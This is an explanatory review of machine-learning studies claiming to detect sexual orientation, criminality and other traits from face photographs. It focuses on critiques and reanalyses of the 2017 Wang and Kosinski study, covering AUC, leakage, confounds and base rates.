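# Replications and critiques of machine-learning studies that claim to detect sensitive traits from images

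## What has been claimed, and which ideas are needed to judge it?

Since 2016, several groups of researchers have trained software on photographs of faces and reported that it could detect traits a face does not obviously show, such as whether someone is gay, has committed a crime, holds conservative views or has autism. Software that estimates age from a photograph is common, and few people doubt that it works, because wrinkles come with age. Criminality and sexual orientation have no comparable established facial signs. The reports drew wide press coverage and anger, and other researchers repeated the studies, reanalyzed their data and criticized their designs.

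The best-known claims are these:

- 2016: Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a neural network could tell ID photographs of criminals in China from those of other people with almost 90% accuracy, a result that Bowyer, King and colleagues attacked in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020).
- 2017: Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University released a study suggesting that software could tell gay from straight people by their dating-site photographs, a claim that Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) placed in a long tradition of face reading.
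- 2020: Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported 97% accuracy at recognising criminals, using mugshots, in a paper they later agreed to retract.
- 2020: Lou Safra and colleagues used an algorithm to score painted portraits from past centuries for trustworthiness, an approach that Spanton and Guest criticised in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022).
- 2021: Kosinski reported that face-recognition software could predict political orientation from everyday photographs.
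- 2024: Kosinski and two co-authors made the political claim again, this time with photographs taken under standard conditions.
- From about 2020: several groups reported that networks could recognise autism in photographs of children.
- Over the same years: others tried to predict personality, for instance how outgoing or conscientious people are, from a single portrait.

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from facial appearance, goes back to ancient Mesopotamia by Undark's account, and Greek authors of Aristotle's time wrote about it. Stark and Hutson's *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022) begins its history with Johann Kaspar Lavater, an eighteenth-century Swiss theologian whose system of collecting and sorting facial features became popular. In 1798 the German physiologist Franz Josef Gall added the theory that became phrenology, the reading of skulls. The British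 statistician Francis Galton later tried and failed to find the criminal type by blending portraits of people charged with crimes. Cesare Lombroso, who founded the Positivist School of criminology in the nineteenth century, taught that criminals are born and that their criminality is visible in their anatomy. Critics of the modern papers bring up this history partly because Nazi officials went on to measure skulls and noses to sort people by race. They also see a technical parallel. Bowyer and colleagues note that Lombroso's work lost its standing because he had no valid control groups, and critics allege that several of the machine-learning studies also used bad comparison groups. Calling a study physiognomy does not refute it, however, and Catherine Stinson, a philosopher whom Stark and Hutson quote, thinks that explaining the errors will do more good than "simply throwing the name around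 as an insult".

### How the studies work

In nearly all of the studies, the researchers gather photographs and label each with the category the model is to learn, such as "gay" or "criminal". They then treat the labels as true, though some may be wrong. A man who looks for women on a dating site gets the label "straight" whether or not he is. A mugshot gets the label "criminal", although American police take mugshots at arrest, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, and some of the people in them have committed no crime.

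Personality studies have a special version of this problem, because many of their labels record what onlookers thought of a face, not what the person is like. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) acknowledges that its model predicts "perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality". Onlookers often agree about who looks trustworthy, so a model can predict their impressions very well without learning anything about who can be trusted.

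Next, a face-recognition network turns each photograph into a face vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Engineers build these networks to decide whether two pictures show the same person, so pictures of one person produce similar lists. The engineers don't choose what each number represents, so a number may vary with jaw width, glasses, lighting, or some mixture of these.

A simple model then learns to separate the groups. It is commonly a logistic regression, which gives each number in the vector a weight, adds up the weighted numbers, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

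score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The x's are the numbers in the face vector, and training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labels. The same logic applies when studies train a network directly on the pictures, as some do, including the two on criminality.

Any flexible model can memorise the photographs it was trained on, so researchers measure accuracy on photographs they have held back. They usually use cross-validation, which means repeatedly training the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. If the data is split into ten parts, they train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

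This only works if the two portions are separate. Leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the training data, and it inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose a dataset has five photographs of each man, and the researchers shuffle all the photographs before splitting them. If four pictures of a man end up in the training data and the fifth in the test data, the model can score well on the fifth by recognising him. Keeping all of one person's pictures in the same portion prevents that. Leakage is also common in other fields that use machine learning. A list that Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University keep on the website for their 2022 paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The paper describes eight types of leakage and uses the word more broadly than the definition above, so not all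 of the listed papers made an error as plain as the shuffled photographs.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Many of these studies report their results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random person with the trait a higher score than a random person without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three people with the trait score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine ways to pair one person from each group. The person with the trait scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

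The classifier needs a cut-off score to label people. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags two of the three people who have the trait and one of the three who lack it, so it is right about four of the six people, or 67%, rather than 89%. Its precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait, is two in three.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait. The base rate in the example is one half, which is unrealistic for most of the traits in question. If there were instead thirty people without the trait, ten at each of the same three scores, the AUC would still be 8/9. But the classifier would flag twelve people, only two of whom have the trait, and precision would drop to 17%.

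Even careful readers confuse accuracy with AUC. Santo (2024), in *Facing Identity*, writes that the best model in the 2017 study of sexual orientation had "an accuracy of 91%" and objects that calling everybody straight would do better. The 2017 figure was an AUC of 0.91. Calling everybody straight ranks everyone equally and so has an AUC of only 0.5. The objection compares the accuracy of that approach with the AUC of the model.

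### Confounds and shortcuts

A study without leakage can still measure the wrong thing. The usual cause is a confound, which is a difference between two groups of images that varies with the trait under study but is not the trait itself.

Bowyer and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which everyone in the "criminal" photographs wears a black hat and everyone in the "non-criminal" photographs wears a white one. A network trained on these photographs could reach 100% accuracy by learning hat colour. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because hat colour would also match the labels in the held-back photographs. The failure would show only when someone tested the network on photographs of people without hats.

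This is called shortcut learning, which means that a model uses a confound instead of the feature its makers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others, the network could guess reasonably well while learning very little about lungs.

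The argument from Geirhos and colleagues that matters most for face studies is that if several rules give the right answer on every picture in a collection, no test on that collection can reveal which rule a network follows. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or the object's position, since stars and moons always appeared in different corners. All three rules also worked on held-back pictures from the same collection. When the experimenters moved the objects to new positions, accuracy fell to random guessing, which showed that the network had learned location. A bigger dataset doesn't solve the problem if the confound comes from how people collected the pictures, because more pictures collected the same way will contain the same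 confound.

Many confounds in photographs of people come from self-presentation, meaning the choices people make, knowingly or not, about how they look, including glasses, make-up, expression, angle and setting. Others, such as the make of camera or the file format, have nothing to do with the person photographed.

### Three questions that get run together

Much of the argument about these papers goes round in circles because the parties are answering different questions.

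One question is whether the two groups' photographs differ. An accurate classifier, properly tested, is good evidence that they do, but it isn't evidence of anything more. In an extreme example, *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used two commercial image models to alter 1,002 AI-generated faces, which belong to nobody and so have no sexual orientation. Each model made one version of each face meant to look gay and another meant to look straight. Classifiers trained on these images distinguished the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy. When both sets came from the same instruction, accuracy stayed close to 50%. The image models had reproduced a stereotype consistently enough for a classifier to detect it.

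A harder question is whether the faces differ in morphology, meaning the shape of the face and its parts, as distinct from grooming, expression or lighting. In Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, the psychologist Alexander Todorov gives examples of how much the choice of picture can affect a result. In an early study, people who guessed at sexual orientation from dating-site photographs were right about 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures. For guesses about social class, it fell from about 57% to 51.5% when standardised photographs replaced dating-site ones. These results show that most of a modest effect can disappear when the photographs change. They don't rule out a difference in faces, because the guesses were made by people, and a network may well find a signal that people miss.

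Measuring the face directly from a photograph is only a partial solution because, as Todorov points out, the distance between camera and head, a slight tilt or a faint expression changes the measurements of features that are supposed to be fixed. If jaws measure wider in one group of pictures, the reason may be that the people in that group held the phone closer.

Another question is whether biology causes the difference. Even if two groups did differ in facial shape under fully standardized conditions, genes or prenatal hormones might explain it, but so might diet, body weight or dental care. The way other people treat someone with a certain kind of face might also explain it, since over the years this may affect how that person behaves. High accuracy in a classifier would not show which explanation is right. That requires evidence about causes, which labelled photographs alone do not provide.

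Defenders and critics of these studies can both be right. A high AUC shows that the photographs differ between groups. Finding that glasses and make-up explain the result is a strong objection to a claim about bones or hormones, but it does not show that the classifier fails on photographs of the same kind.

### Replication and reanalysis

Researchers have checked these studies by replication, which means repeating a study's method on newly collected data, and by reanalysis, which means rerunning or varying a study's analysis on the original data. In their *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang list two successful replications of the 2017 study by other teams, both with independently collected photographs.

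Repeating a study with new pictures can help show whether the first result was a fluke caused by an odd batch. It can't rule out a confound that is also present in the new pictures. For example, if only the criminals wear black hats in both sets of photographs, a classifier that detects hats will appear to detect criminals in both. A successful replication on new dating-site photographs therefore doesn't show whether the classifier relies on faces or on the habits of people who post such photographs, unless the new team also changes something about the pictures.

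Reanalysis can test which cues a model relies on, because the analyst can blur the faces, mask them or remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. It can also reveal leakage and simple mistakes. It cannot show that the result holds for people outside the original sample. It also requires the original data, and a close reading of the paper is a poor substitute. When Kapoor and Narayanan examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars, every paper that claimed complex models beat older statistical methods failed to reproduce because of leakage, and none of the errors could be detected from the text. Kosinski and Wang posted anonymised data from their study of sexual orientation, which allowed others to reanalyse it.

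## What did the 2017 study of sexual orientation do and find?

*Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation…* consists of seven connected studies. Wang and Kosinski released it online in 2017, and the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology printed it in 2018. In the main study, they trained a classifier on dating-site photographs. In the others, they tried to find out what the classifier had picked up on, whether people could do as well, and whether it also worked on Facebook photographs.

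### The photographs

Wang and Kosinski collected pictures from public profiles on an American dating website and labelled each person gay or straight based on the gender of the partner they were seeking. Howard (2017), a data scientist who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, says they started with about 70,000 people.

The researchers filtered out most of the pictures. They used Face++, a face-detection program, to locate the face in each picture, and discarded pictures that showed several people, an unclear face or a face turned away from the camera. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked that each face looked adult, white and of the gender stated in the profile. Four of six workers had to agree. Finally, the researchers removed some users at random so that the gay and straight groups matched in size and age. Without that step, a classifier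 might have scored well just by estimating age.

This left 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, roughly one in five of the original pool, with an average of 2.4 photographs each. The sample had 3,947 gay men, 3,441 lesbians, and the same numbers of straight men and women. An anonymous psychologist later reported that the posted data did not reproduce these counts. Gelman shared the report in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* but did not check the data himself.

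It is hard to judge how well these people represent gay and straight Americans, partly because the authors did not name the website. Dan Simpson (2017), in *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones*, points out that gay dating sites often cater to particular subgroups, so readers need to know which site it was. Simpson, a statistician who is gay, also worries that butch lesbians and feminine gay men may have failed the gender check more often than other people, since strangers had to agree that they looked like their stated gender. If so, the check probably made classification harder by removing some of the people who looked least like their straight counterparts.

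Every man labelled gay had chosen his pictures to attract men, and every man labelled straight had chosen his to attract women. Simpson says he uses different profile pictures on different sites for this reason. Because the intended audience always varied with the label, filtering and age-matching could not separate the two.

### The classifier

The researchers used VGG-Face, a face-recognition network from the University of Oxford, to convert each photograph into a face vector of 4,096 numbers. They didn't retrain the network. They chose it partly because the output of a program built to recognise people should depend on features that stay the same from one picture to the next, although critics have since shown that its output also varies with expression and head position.

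With 4,096 numbers per picture and fewer than 15,000 people, a model can easily find patterns that exist only by chance. Wang and Kosinski took two precautions. They compressed the vectors to 500 dimensions with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds numbers which tend to rise and fall together and replaces them with a smaller set of combinations. Then they fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a method called LASSO. LASSO picks the weights that minimise

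misfit to the labels + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₅₀₀|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A dimension that improves the fit only slightly isn't worth its penalty, so its weight falls to zero and the model ignores it.

The study measured performance by 20-fold cross-validation. Its technology was not new. Howard says the approach is the first technique fast.ai teaches in its introductory course, and that a trained model of this kind runs in under 20 seconds on a server that costs 90 cents an hour to rent.

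### The results

All the figures below are AUCs, although the authors usually call them "accuracy". Chance is .50.

| What made the prediction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph per person | .81 | .71 |
| Classifier, five photographs per person | .91 | .83 |
| Human judges, one photograph per person | .61 | .54 |
| Positions of all facial landmarks, five photographs | .85 | .70 |
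| Outline of the face only, five photographs | .75 | .63 |
| Femininity score only | .57 | .58 |

The .91 that most people remember is for five photographs of each man. Since the average person in the sample supplied only 2.4, it comes from a fraction of the sample. More photographs help because the oddities of any one picture, such as a shadow or a half-closed eye, matter less. But they don't remove the effect of habits that recur in all of a person's pictures. If a man wears glasses in every photograph, having five makes the glasses easier to detect.

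Every classifier that used the photographs or landmarks did worse on women than on men, and so did the human judges. Simpson suggests that sampling bias may be part of the reason, but the study was not designed to explain the gap.

### The comparison with people

The human judges were Mechanical Turk workers, who had to say which of two people was more likely to be gay. They did better than chance with men, scoring .61 to the classifier's .81, and only slightly better than chance with women. Wang and Kosinski concluded from the gap between the judges and the classifier that faces hold "much more information about sexual orientation than can be perceived" by the human brain.

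That conclusion is too strong. The classifier had learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the workers had seen none. Howard argues that a fair contest would let people study many of the labelled photographs before guessing. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on misleading uses of data, adds that people may see all the relevant cues and still combine them badly. Similarly, a computer that has learned blackjack will beat untrained people because it makes better bets from the cards everyone can see, not because it can see marks on the backs of the cards.

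The same may be true of photographs. A person can notice that one man wears a baseball cap and another is clean-shaven and wears glasses, but not know how much weight to give each fact. Logistic regression is very good at setting such weights. So the comparison supports the paper's title, at least for these photographs and untrained judges, but it doesn't show that the classifier found anything people can't see.

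### What was the classifier using?

To see which parts of a picture mattered, Wang and Kosinski covered one small area at a time and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. Their heat maps showed faces in red, meaning that covering those areas changed the score a lot, and backgrounds in blue, meaning that covering them changed it little.

This is decent evidence that the classifier did not rely on the background of the photos. It is much weaker evidence that it relied on face shape, because beards, glasses and eye make-up are also on the face. Howard notes that the maps don't show how much more the red areas mattered, or in what way.

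The researchers also made composite faces by blending pictures of the people the classifier had ranked as most and least likely to be gay. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang describe the composite gay man as having a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the straight one. The composite lesbian had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the straight woman. They also list many differences unrelated to bone structure. Lesbians smiled less and wore less eye make-up and less revealing clothes. Straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps, which shadowed the composites' foreheads.

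Each composite blends 100 faces, and each average outline 500, all from the extremes of the classifier's ranking. As Calling Bullshit explains, they therefore exaggerate whatever separates the groups. The composite straight man may have a goatee only because men with goatees are very likely to be straight, which puts them at the far end of the ranking, even if most straight men don't have one. The authors also didn't test whether any particular feature, such as jaw width, differed between gay and straight people in the sample as a whole.

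The better evidence for shape comes from a model that received only landmarks, the positions of points along the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and edge of the face. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis that later repeated parts of the work, reports this model's AUC as .85 for men and .70 for women. The full classifier scored .91 and .83 with the same number of photographs, so the landmarks alone came fairly close for men. The outline of the face alone reached .75 and .63.

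These are the most interesting numbers in the paper, because a list of landmark positions contains no skin tone, eyeshadow or lighting. The authors argue that people can't easily change the contour of their faces, so grooming is an unlikely explanation. Colour can't directly explain the result, but the landmarks record where features appear in a flat picture, and those positions also shift with a smile or a change in camera angle.

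The researchers used a gender-classification program to score how feminine each face was. On average, gay men scored as somewhat more feminine than straight men, and lesbians as somewhat more masculine than straight women, but the groups overlapped heavily. The femininity score's AUC of .57 is not far from chance (.50), so overall femininity, as this program measured it, can account for only a small part of the full classifier's AUC of .81.

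### The link to prenatal hormones

Androgens are hormones, such as testosterone, that guide male development before birth. According to the prenatal hormone theory, male fetuses exposed to too little androgen tend to become gay men, and female fetuses exposed to too much tend to become lesbians. Androgens also influence the shape of the face. The authors therefore predicted that gay men would have smaller jaws and chins, slimmer eyebrows, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and that lesbians would differ from straight women in the opposite direction.

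They stated the link with varying confidence. In an early version of the paper, quoted by Calling Bullshit, they wrote that the results "provide strong support" for the theory. They later wrote only that the findings were consistent with it. In the *Author Note*, they wrote that the study was "neither designed nor intended" to explore the theory or the origins of sexual orientation. That is hard to reconcile with one of the goals they gave in the paper, to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) quote that line in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* and reply that the data provide no evidence on the question.

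The argument also changed direction. The early version presented the faces as evidence for the theory. The *Author Note* instead uses the theory to argue that the classifier is more likely to be detecting something real, because the theory predicts gender-atypical features and the classifier seemed to find them. An argument like this can have some force if the theory is well established on other grounds. Kosinski and Wang call it the most widely accepted explanation of sexual orientation, but the sociologist Greggor Mattson, whom Howard cites, denies that it is widely accepted. PsyPost's *Prenatal hormones play a major role in sexual orientation development* (2023) reported a new study in the theory's favour but still described the earlier research as inconclusive.

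Calling Bullshit argues, decisively in my view, that the study put the prenatal hormone theory at almost no risk. If the faces had shown no difference, a supporter could have blamed the poor quality of dating-site photographs, or said that prenatal hormones mainly affect behaviour. Because the theory would have survived either result, the study's finding doesn't add much support for it.

The authors also offered a hormonal explanation for skin tone. Brighter pictures of men got slightly higher scores for being gay, and the authors noted in a footnote that testosterone can darken skin. The correlation was 0.19, so brightness accounts for under 4% of the variation in the scores. A camera filter would also brighten a picture. The authors were more careful about beards, and left open whether gay men had less facial hair because less of it grew or because of fashion.

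### The Facebook test

The results so far all came from photographs on one dating website, so the classifier might have worked only there. To check, the researchers tested it on men's photographs from Facebook. They identified 50 Facebook pages popular with gay men, such as "I love being Gay" and "Manhunt", and labelled a man as gay if his profile said he was interested in men and he had liked at least two of the pages. In total, 918 men met both criteria.

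Kosinski and Wang had no straight men from Facebook because they had found no reliable way to identify them, so they compared the 918 gay men from Facebook with men from the dating site. The classifier distinguished the gay Facebook users from straight dating-site users 74% of the time and from gay dating-site users 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Kosinski and Wang concluded that the classifier had performed about as well as before, and that the dating-site pictures were no more revealing than ordinary profile pictures.

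Gay men's Facebook photographs got scores much like those of gay men's photographs on the dating site. This suggests that the classifier did not rely mainly on a quirk of the dating site's gay profiles, such as the way the site processed those pictures. If it had, the Facebook photographs should have lost their high scores.

The Facebook test can't show that the classifier tells gay men from straight men on Facebook, because it didn't compare those two groups. Suppose that straight men on the dating site typically score 0.3 and gay men there 0.6, but that men on Facebook, gay or straight, typically score 0.6 because people light or frame their pictures differently there. The classifier would be useless on Facebook. Yet gay Facebook users would still outscore straight dating-site users most of the time and be almost indistinguishable from gay dating-site users, which are the two results the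 paper reported.

I doubt that this is the full explanation, because Facebook pictures in general would have to score exactly the same as gay dating-site pictures by coincidence. But a milder version is quite plausible. The 74% overstates how well the classifier would do among Facebook users if Facebook pictures generally score a little high, and understates it if they score a little low. Nobody can tell which without data on straight Facebook users. Even at face value, 74% is below the 81% that the classifier reached with one dating-site photograph, and Howard does not consider it a strong result.

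The choice of men is another problem. Someone who publicly lists an interest in men and follows "Manhunt" is open about being gay and may well want his picture to convey it. Simpson doubts that such men are typical. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, raise a more basic problem. They argue that the important distinction is between pictures people post of themselves and pictures someone else takes under standard conditions. People post their own pictures on both sites, so testing the classifier on the second site doesn't remove the effect of self-presentation. The test also included no women, for whom the classifier was already weaker.

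### The limits the authors accept

Wang and Kosinski acknowledged many of the study's limitations. They studied only white people in the United States because they could not obtain a more diverse sample. They expect similar results for other groups because they think similar biological and cultural factors apply. They offer no data to support this, and Simpson is very sceptical of it. They did not include a bisexual category, and they accept that some of the people they labelled gay or straight may have been bisexual.

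They also accept that some labels may be wrong for other reasons, though they think people on dating sites have little reason to lie. They think correcting the mistakes would most likely raise the accuracy, which would be true if the mistakes were random. But a gay man who is not out, and whose profile says he is looking for women, probably presents himself much as straight men do, so the classifier probably gives him a low score. Relabelling him as gay would turn a prediction that had counted as correct into an error.

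Wang and Kosinski treat their use of dating-site photographs as the study's most serious limitation, because such pictures might be unusually revealing. Besides citing the Facebook test and the choice of VGG-Face, they argue that the pictures can't have revealed much, "at least, not to humans", because the human judges did no better with them than people in earlier studies had done with standardised laboratory pictures. But the paper's main claim is that software finds information in these photographs that people miss. Extra information of that kind would not have helped the human judges, so their results can't show that it was absent.

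The authors agree that gay and straight people in their sample differed in grooming as well as in facial shape. They say that even if grooming explained all their results, the threat to privacy might not be smaller, because people make many grooming choices without noticing.

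## What do its accuracy figures mean outside the test sample?

An AUC of .91 means that, given five photographs each of two men, one gay and one straight, the classifier picks out the gay man 91% of the time. It does not mean that the classifier labels 91% of people correctly. Outside the study, photographs don't come in such pairs, so anyone using the classifier has to judge one person at a time. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* calls the paired task much easier and compares it to showing baggage handlers two X-rays and telling them that one contains a gun.

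Howard (2017), in *Can Neural Nets Detect Sexual Orientation?*, calls the study's use of "accuracy" for an AUC "quite misleading," and it did mislead people, including critics. Gelman and colleagues write that the algorithm classified 70 to 80 percent of cases correctly, apparently because they read the single-photograph AUCs of .71 and .81 as percentages of people.

### The example of 1,000 men

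In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang give an example that is easier to interpret. They imagine a classifier with an AUC of .91 ranking 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by score, and count the gay men at the top of the ranking. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Men flagged as gay | Gay men among them | Precision | Gay men missed | Men labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
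| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 61 | 938 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 47 | 946 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 23 | 924 |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 70 | 930 |

A random hundred of these men would include about seven gay men, so finding 47 is nearly a sevenfold improvement. The paper points out that even a perfect classifier would make 30 mistakes if it had to flag 100 men, because only 70 of the men are gay. When the classifier flags only ten men, its precision rises to nine in ten, but it misses the other 61 gay men.

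The example assumes that the AUC of .91 would hold for these 1,000 men. It might if they resembled the men in the study and each supplied five pictures. Howard thinks the model would probably work on similar populations, but says the main study can't show how similar they would need to be.

A base rate of 7% is also high. In a British survey of 15,162 people, 1.5% of men called themselves gay and another 1.0% bisexual (Geary, Tanton and colleagues, 2018, *Sexual identity, attraction and behaviour in Britain*). In the United States, Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* (2026) reports that 17% of LGBTQ+ adults identify as gay. That is about 1.5% of all adults, or roughly 3% of men if nearly all of them are men. The magazine Metro Weekly broke down the same data by sex and reported that 5.6% of men identify as LGBTQ. The true shares may be higher, because some gay men won't tell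 an interviewer that they are gay. A broader definition also gets closer to 7%, since 6.5% of the British men had at some time felt attracted to a man. But most of those men called themselves heterosexual, and few are likely to be looking for men on a dating site.

### How precision falls with the AUC

The study's best result was an AUC of .91. With one photograph per man the AUC was .81, and later replications reported lower figures than the original. A simple model can illustrate how a lower AUC affects precision. Its assumptions are that scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, that 7% of men are gay, and that the cut-off produces the same error rate in both groups.

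Let straight men's scores average 0 and gay men's average d, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If you subtract a random straight man's score from a random gay man's, the difference averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Equal error rates put the cut-off halfway between the two averages, at d/2. The share of gay men who score above it, known as the sensitivity, is Φ(d/2). Combining the two expressions gives

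sensitivity = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

For an AUC of .91, Φ⁻¹(.91) is 1.34. Dividing by √2 gives 0.95, and Φ(0.95) is about .83. The classifier therefore flags about 83% of gay men and 17% of straight men as gay. Among 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, it flags 58 gay men and about 160 of the 930 straight men. Of the roughly 218 men flagged, 58 are gay, a precision of 27%.

| AUC | Share of each group labelled correctly | Precision at that cut-off | Gay men in the top 100 | Gay men in the top 10 |
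|---|---|---|---|---|
| .91 | 83% | 27% | 44 | 9 |
| .81 | 73% | 17% | 30 | 6 |
| .66 | 61% | 11% | 16 | 2 |

These figures are illustrative, because the model assumes bell curves and real scores may not follow them. Still, its results are close to the paper's own example. At an AUC of .91, the model puts 44 gay men in the top 100, 22 in the top 30 and 9 in the top 10, compared with 47, 23 and 9 in the paper.

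Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the AUC. If 3% of men are gay, precision at an AUC of .91 drops from 27% to 13%. For women, the study's AUC with one photograph was .71, and precision would be about 5% at a 3% base rate.

Critics made similar calculations in 2017 and 2018, usually by treating 91% or 90% as the share of each group that the classifier gets right. In The New York Times' *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a ‘Gaydar’ Machine* (2017), the psychologist William Cox imagines 1,000 people, 50 of them gay, and a scan that is "91 percent accurate". It flags 130 people, of whom 85, nearly two-thirds, are straight. His arithmetic is correct, but an AUC of .91 corresponds to about 83% in each group, not 91%, so he overestimated the classifier's accuracy. With the same base rate and equal error rates, about four in five of the flagged people would be straight.

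Gelman and colleagues give the general formula. If p is the base rate, α the share of gay people whom the classifier labels correctly, and β the same share for straight people, then

precision = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

They use a base rate of 4% and set α and β at 90%, which gives 27%. This matches the 27% above only by coincidence, since they assume a better classifier and a rarer trait.

They go too far, however, when they write that the study's results don't suggest that more than half of the people it flagged in the general population would be gay. The share depends on the cut-off. In the study's example, 77% of the 30 men ranked most likely to be gay are gay. Even with a 4% base rate, the bell-curve model puts about seven gay men in the top ten, provided the AUC of .91 holds.

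Dan Simpson makes a related mistake in the discussion under *Your lallies look like darts, and you've got nanti carts* (2018), a blog post about the study. He writes that a classifier would need 99% accuracy on both gay and straight people for three in four of the people it flags to be gay. The study's top 30 meets that three-in-four target, even though the classifier finds only a third of the gay men. It flags only seven of the 930 straight men, so it classifies 99% of them correctly. High precision requires a classifier to flag very few straight people, but not to find most gay people.

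### Would it be better to call everyone straight?

If 7% of people are gay, someone who calls everybody straight will be right 93% of the time, which sounds better than the model's 91%. Santo mistakes the AUC for an accuracy, and so do Kosinski and Wang in their reply, where they concede that the objection is correct and that their best model "had an accuracy of 91%".

The critics are right that the classifier often does worse than calling everyone straight, which labels 930 of the 1,000 men correctly. The classifier labels about 830 correctly with equal error rates, and 924 when it flags the top 100. But it does better with a stricter cut-off, since flagging only the top 30 gives 946 correct labels. This result from the study's own example could have been used to answer the objection.

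Instead they argued, again correctly, that raw accuracy is the wrong measure. They gave the textbook example of a disease that affects one person in a hundred and a test that is 99% accurate. Calling everyone healthy is also 99% accurate, but it finds no patients. Among 10,000 people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 99 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so half of those it flags have the disease. This makes the test very useful to a doctor deciding whom to examine further.

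Kosinski and Wang are less convincing when they compare their classifier with mammograms, whose accuracy they put at 85%. An abnormal mammogram leads to further tests, such as a biopsy, which can correct a false alarm, but no comparable test exists for sexual orientation.

### The categories and the setting

Gelman and colleagues mainly argue that taking a social matter into the laboratory can strip away its context, an error they call "decontextualized measurement". It treats something like sexual orientation as if it were a throat infection, where the bacteria are either present or absent. "Gaydar", the slang term for the ability to tell that someone is gay, originally described how gay people recognised one another while staying inconspicuous to everybody else. Gelman and colleagues think a study that sorts photographs into two equal piles leaves out most of what made this interesting.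 They say they don't intend to reject Wang and Kosinski's classification results, so some of their points may affect only how those results are interpreted.

One criticism is that the studies reduce a continuous scale to a yes-or-no choice. Gelman and colleagues propose adding at least an "unsure" category for people near the boundary. In the example of 1,000 men, a user might flag the 30 with the highest scores, label the next 70 unsure and leave the other 900 unflagged. About 77% of the flagged men would be gay, compared with 34% of the unsure group and under 3% of the rest. This reports the result more honestly than a single cut-off, though Gelman and colleagues accept that it doesn't solve the whole problem. It also doesn't change the AUC, which is calculated from the full ranking without a cut-off.

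The study's use of only two categories, gay and straight, is a more serious problem. Sharpe and Raj (2017), in *Using AI to determine queer sexuality is misconceived and dangerous*, object to the exclusion of bisexual, transgender and intersex people. According to Gallup, bisexual people make up more than half of LGBTQ+ adults in the United States. Kosinski and Wang reply that the study still distinguishes gay from straight people. But outside the test, the classifier would also score bisexual people, and the study has no data on what those scores would be. Its precision figures therefore don't apply to a whole population, although its finding about gay and straight people still holds.

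The labels are another problem because they record the partner each person was seeking. Simpson objects that what people do and how they identify overlap but aren't the same. In Geary and colleagues' survey, among people who had had sex with someone of the same sex in the past five years, 28% of the men and 45% of the women identified as heterosexual. Attraction also differs from identity. In *Prevalence of Sexual Orientation Across 28 Nations*, an average of 90.0% of men identified as heterosexual, but only 82.6% reported being predominantly not attracted to men.

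Labelling orientation by the partner sought doesn't undermine the finding if it is described narrowly, as a difference between men who look for men on a dating site and men who look for women there. Looking for men on a dating site is a fairly good sign of being attracted to men. The result is harder to extend to people whose identity, attraction and behaviour don't match, since they are probably scarce among those who openly seek same-sex partners online. The label also weakens the biological interpretation, because anyone who thinks that hormones shape orientation has to say whether they shape desire, behaviour or identity, and the partner sought can't separate these. Sandelson (2018) accuses the researchers of treating orientation as fixed and essential and of ignoring decades of research on how it varies between cultures.

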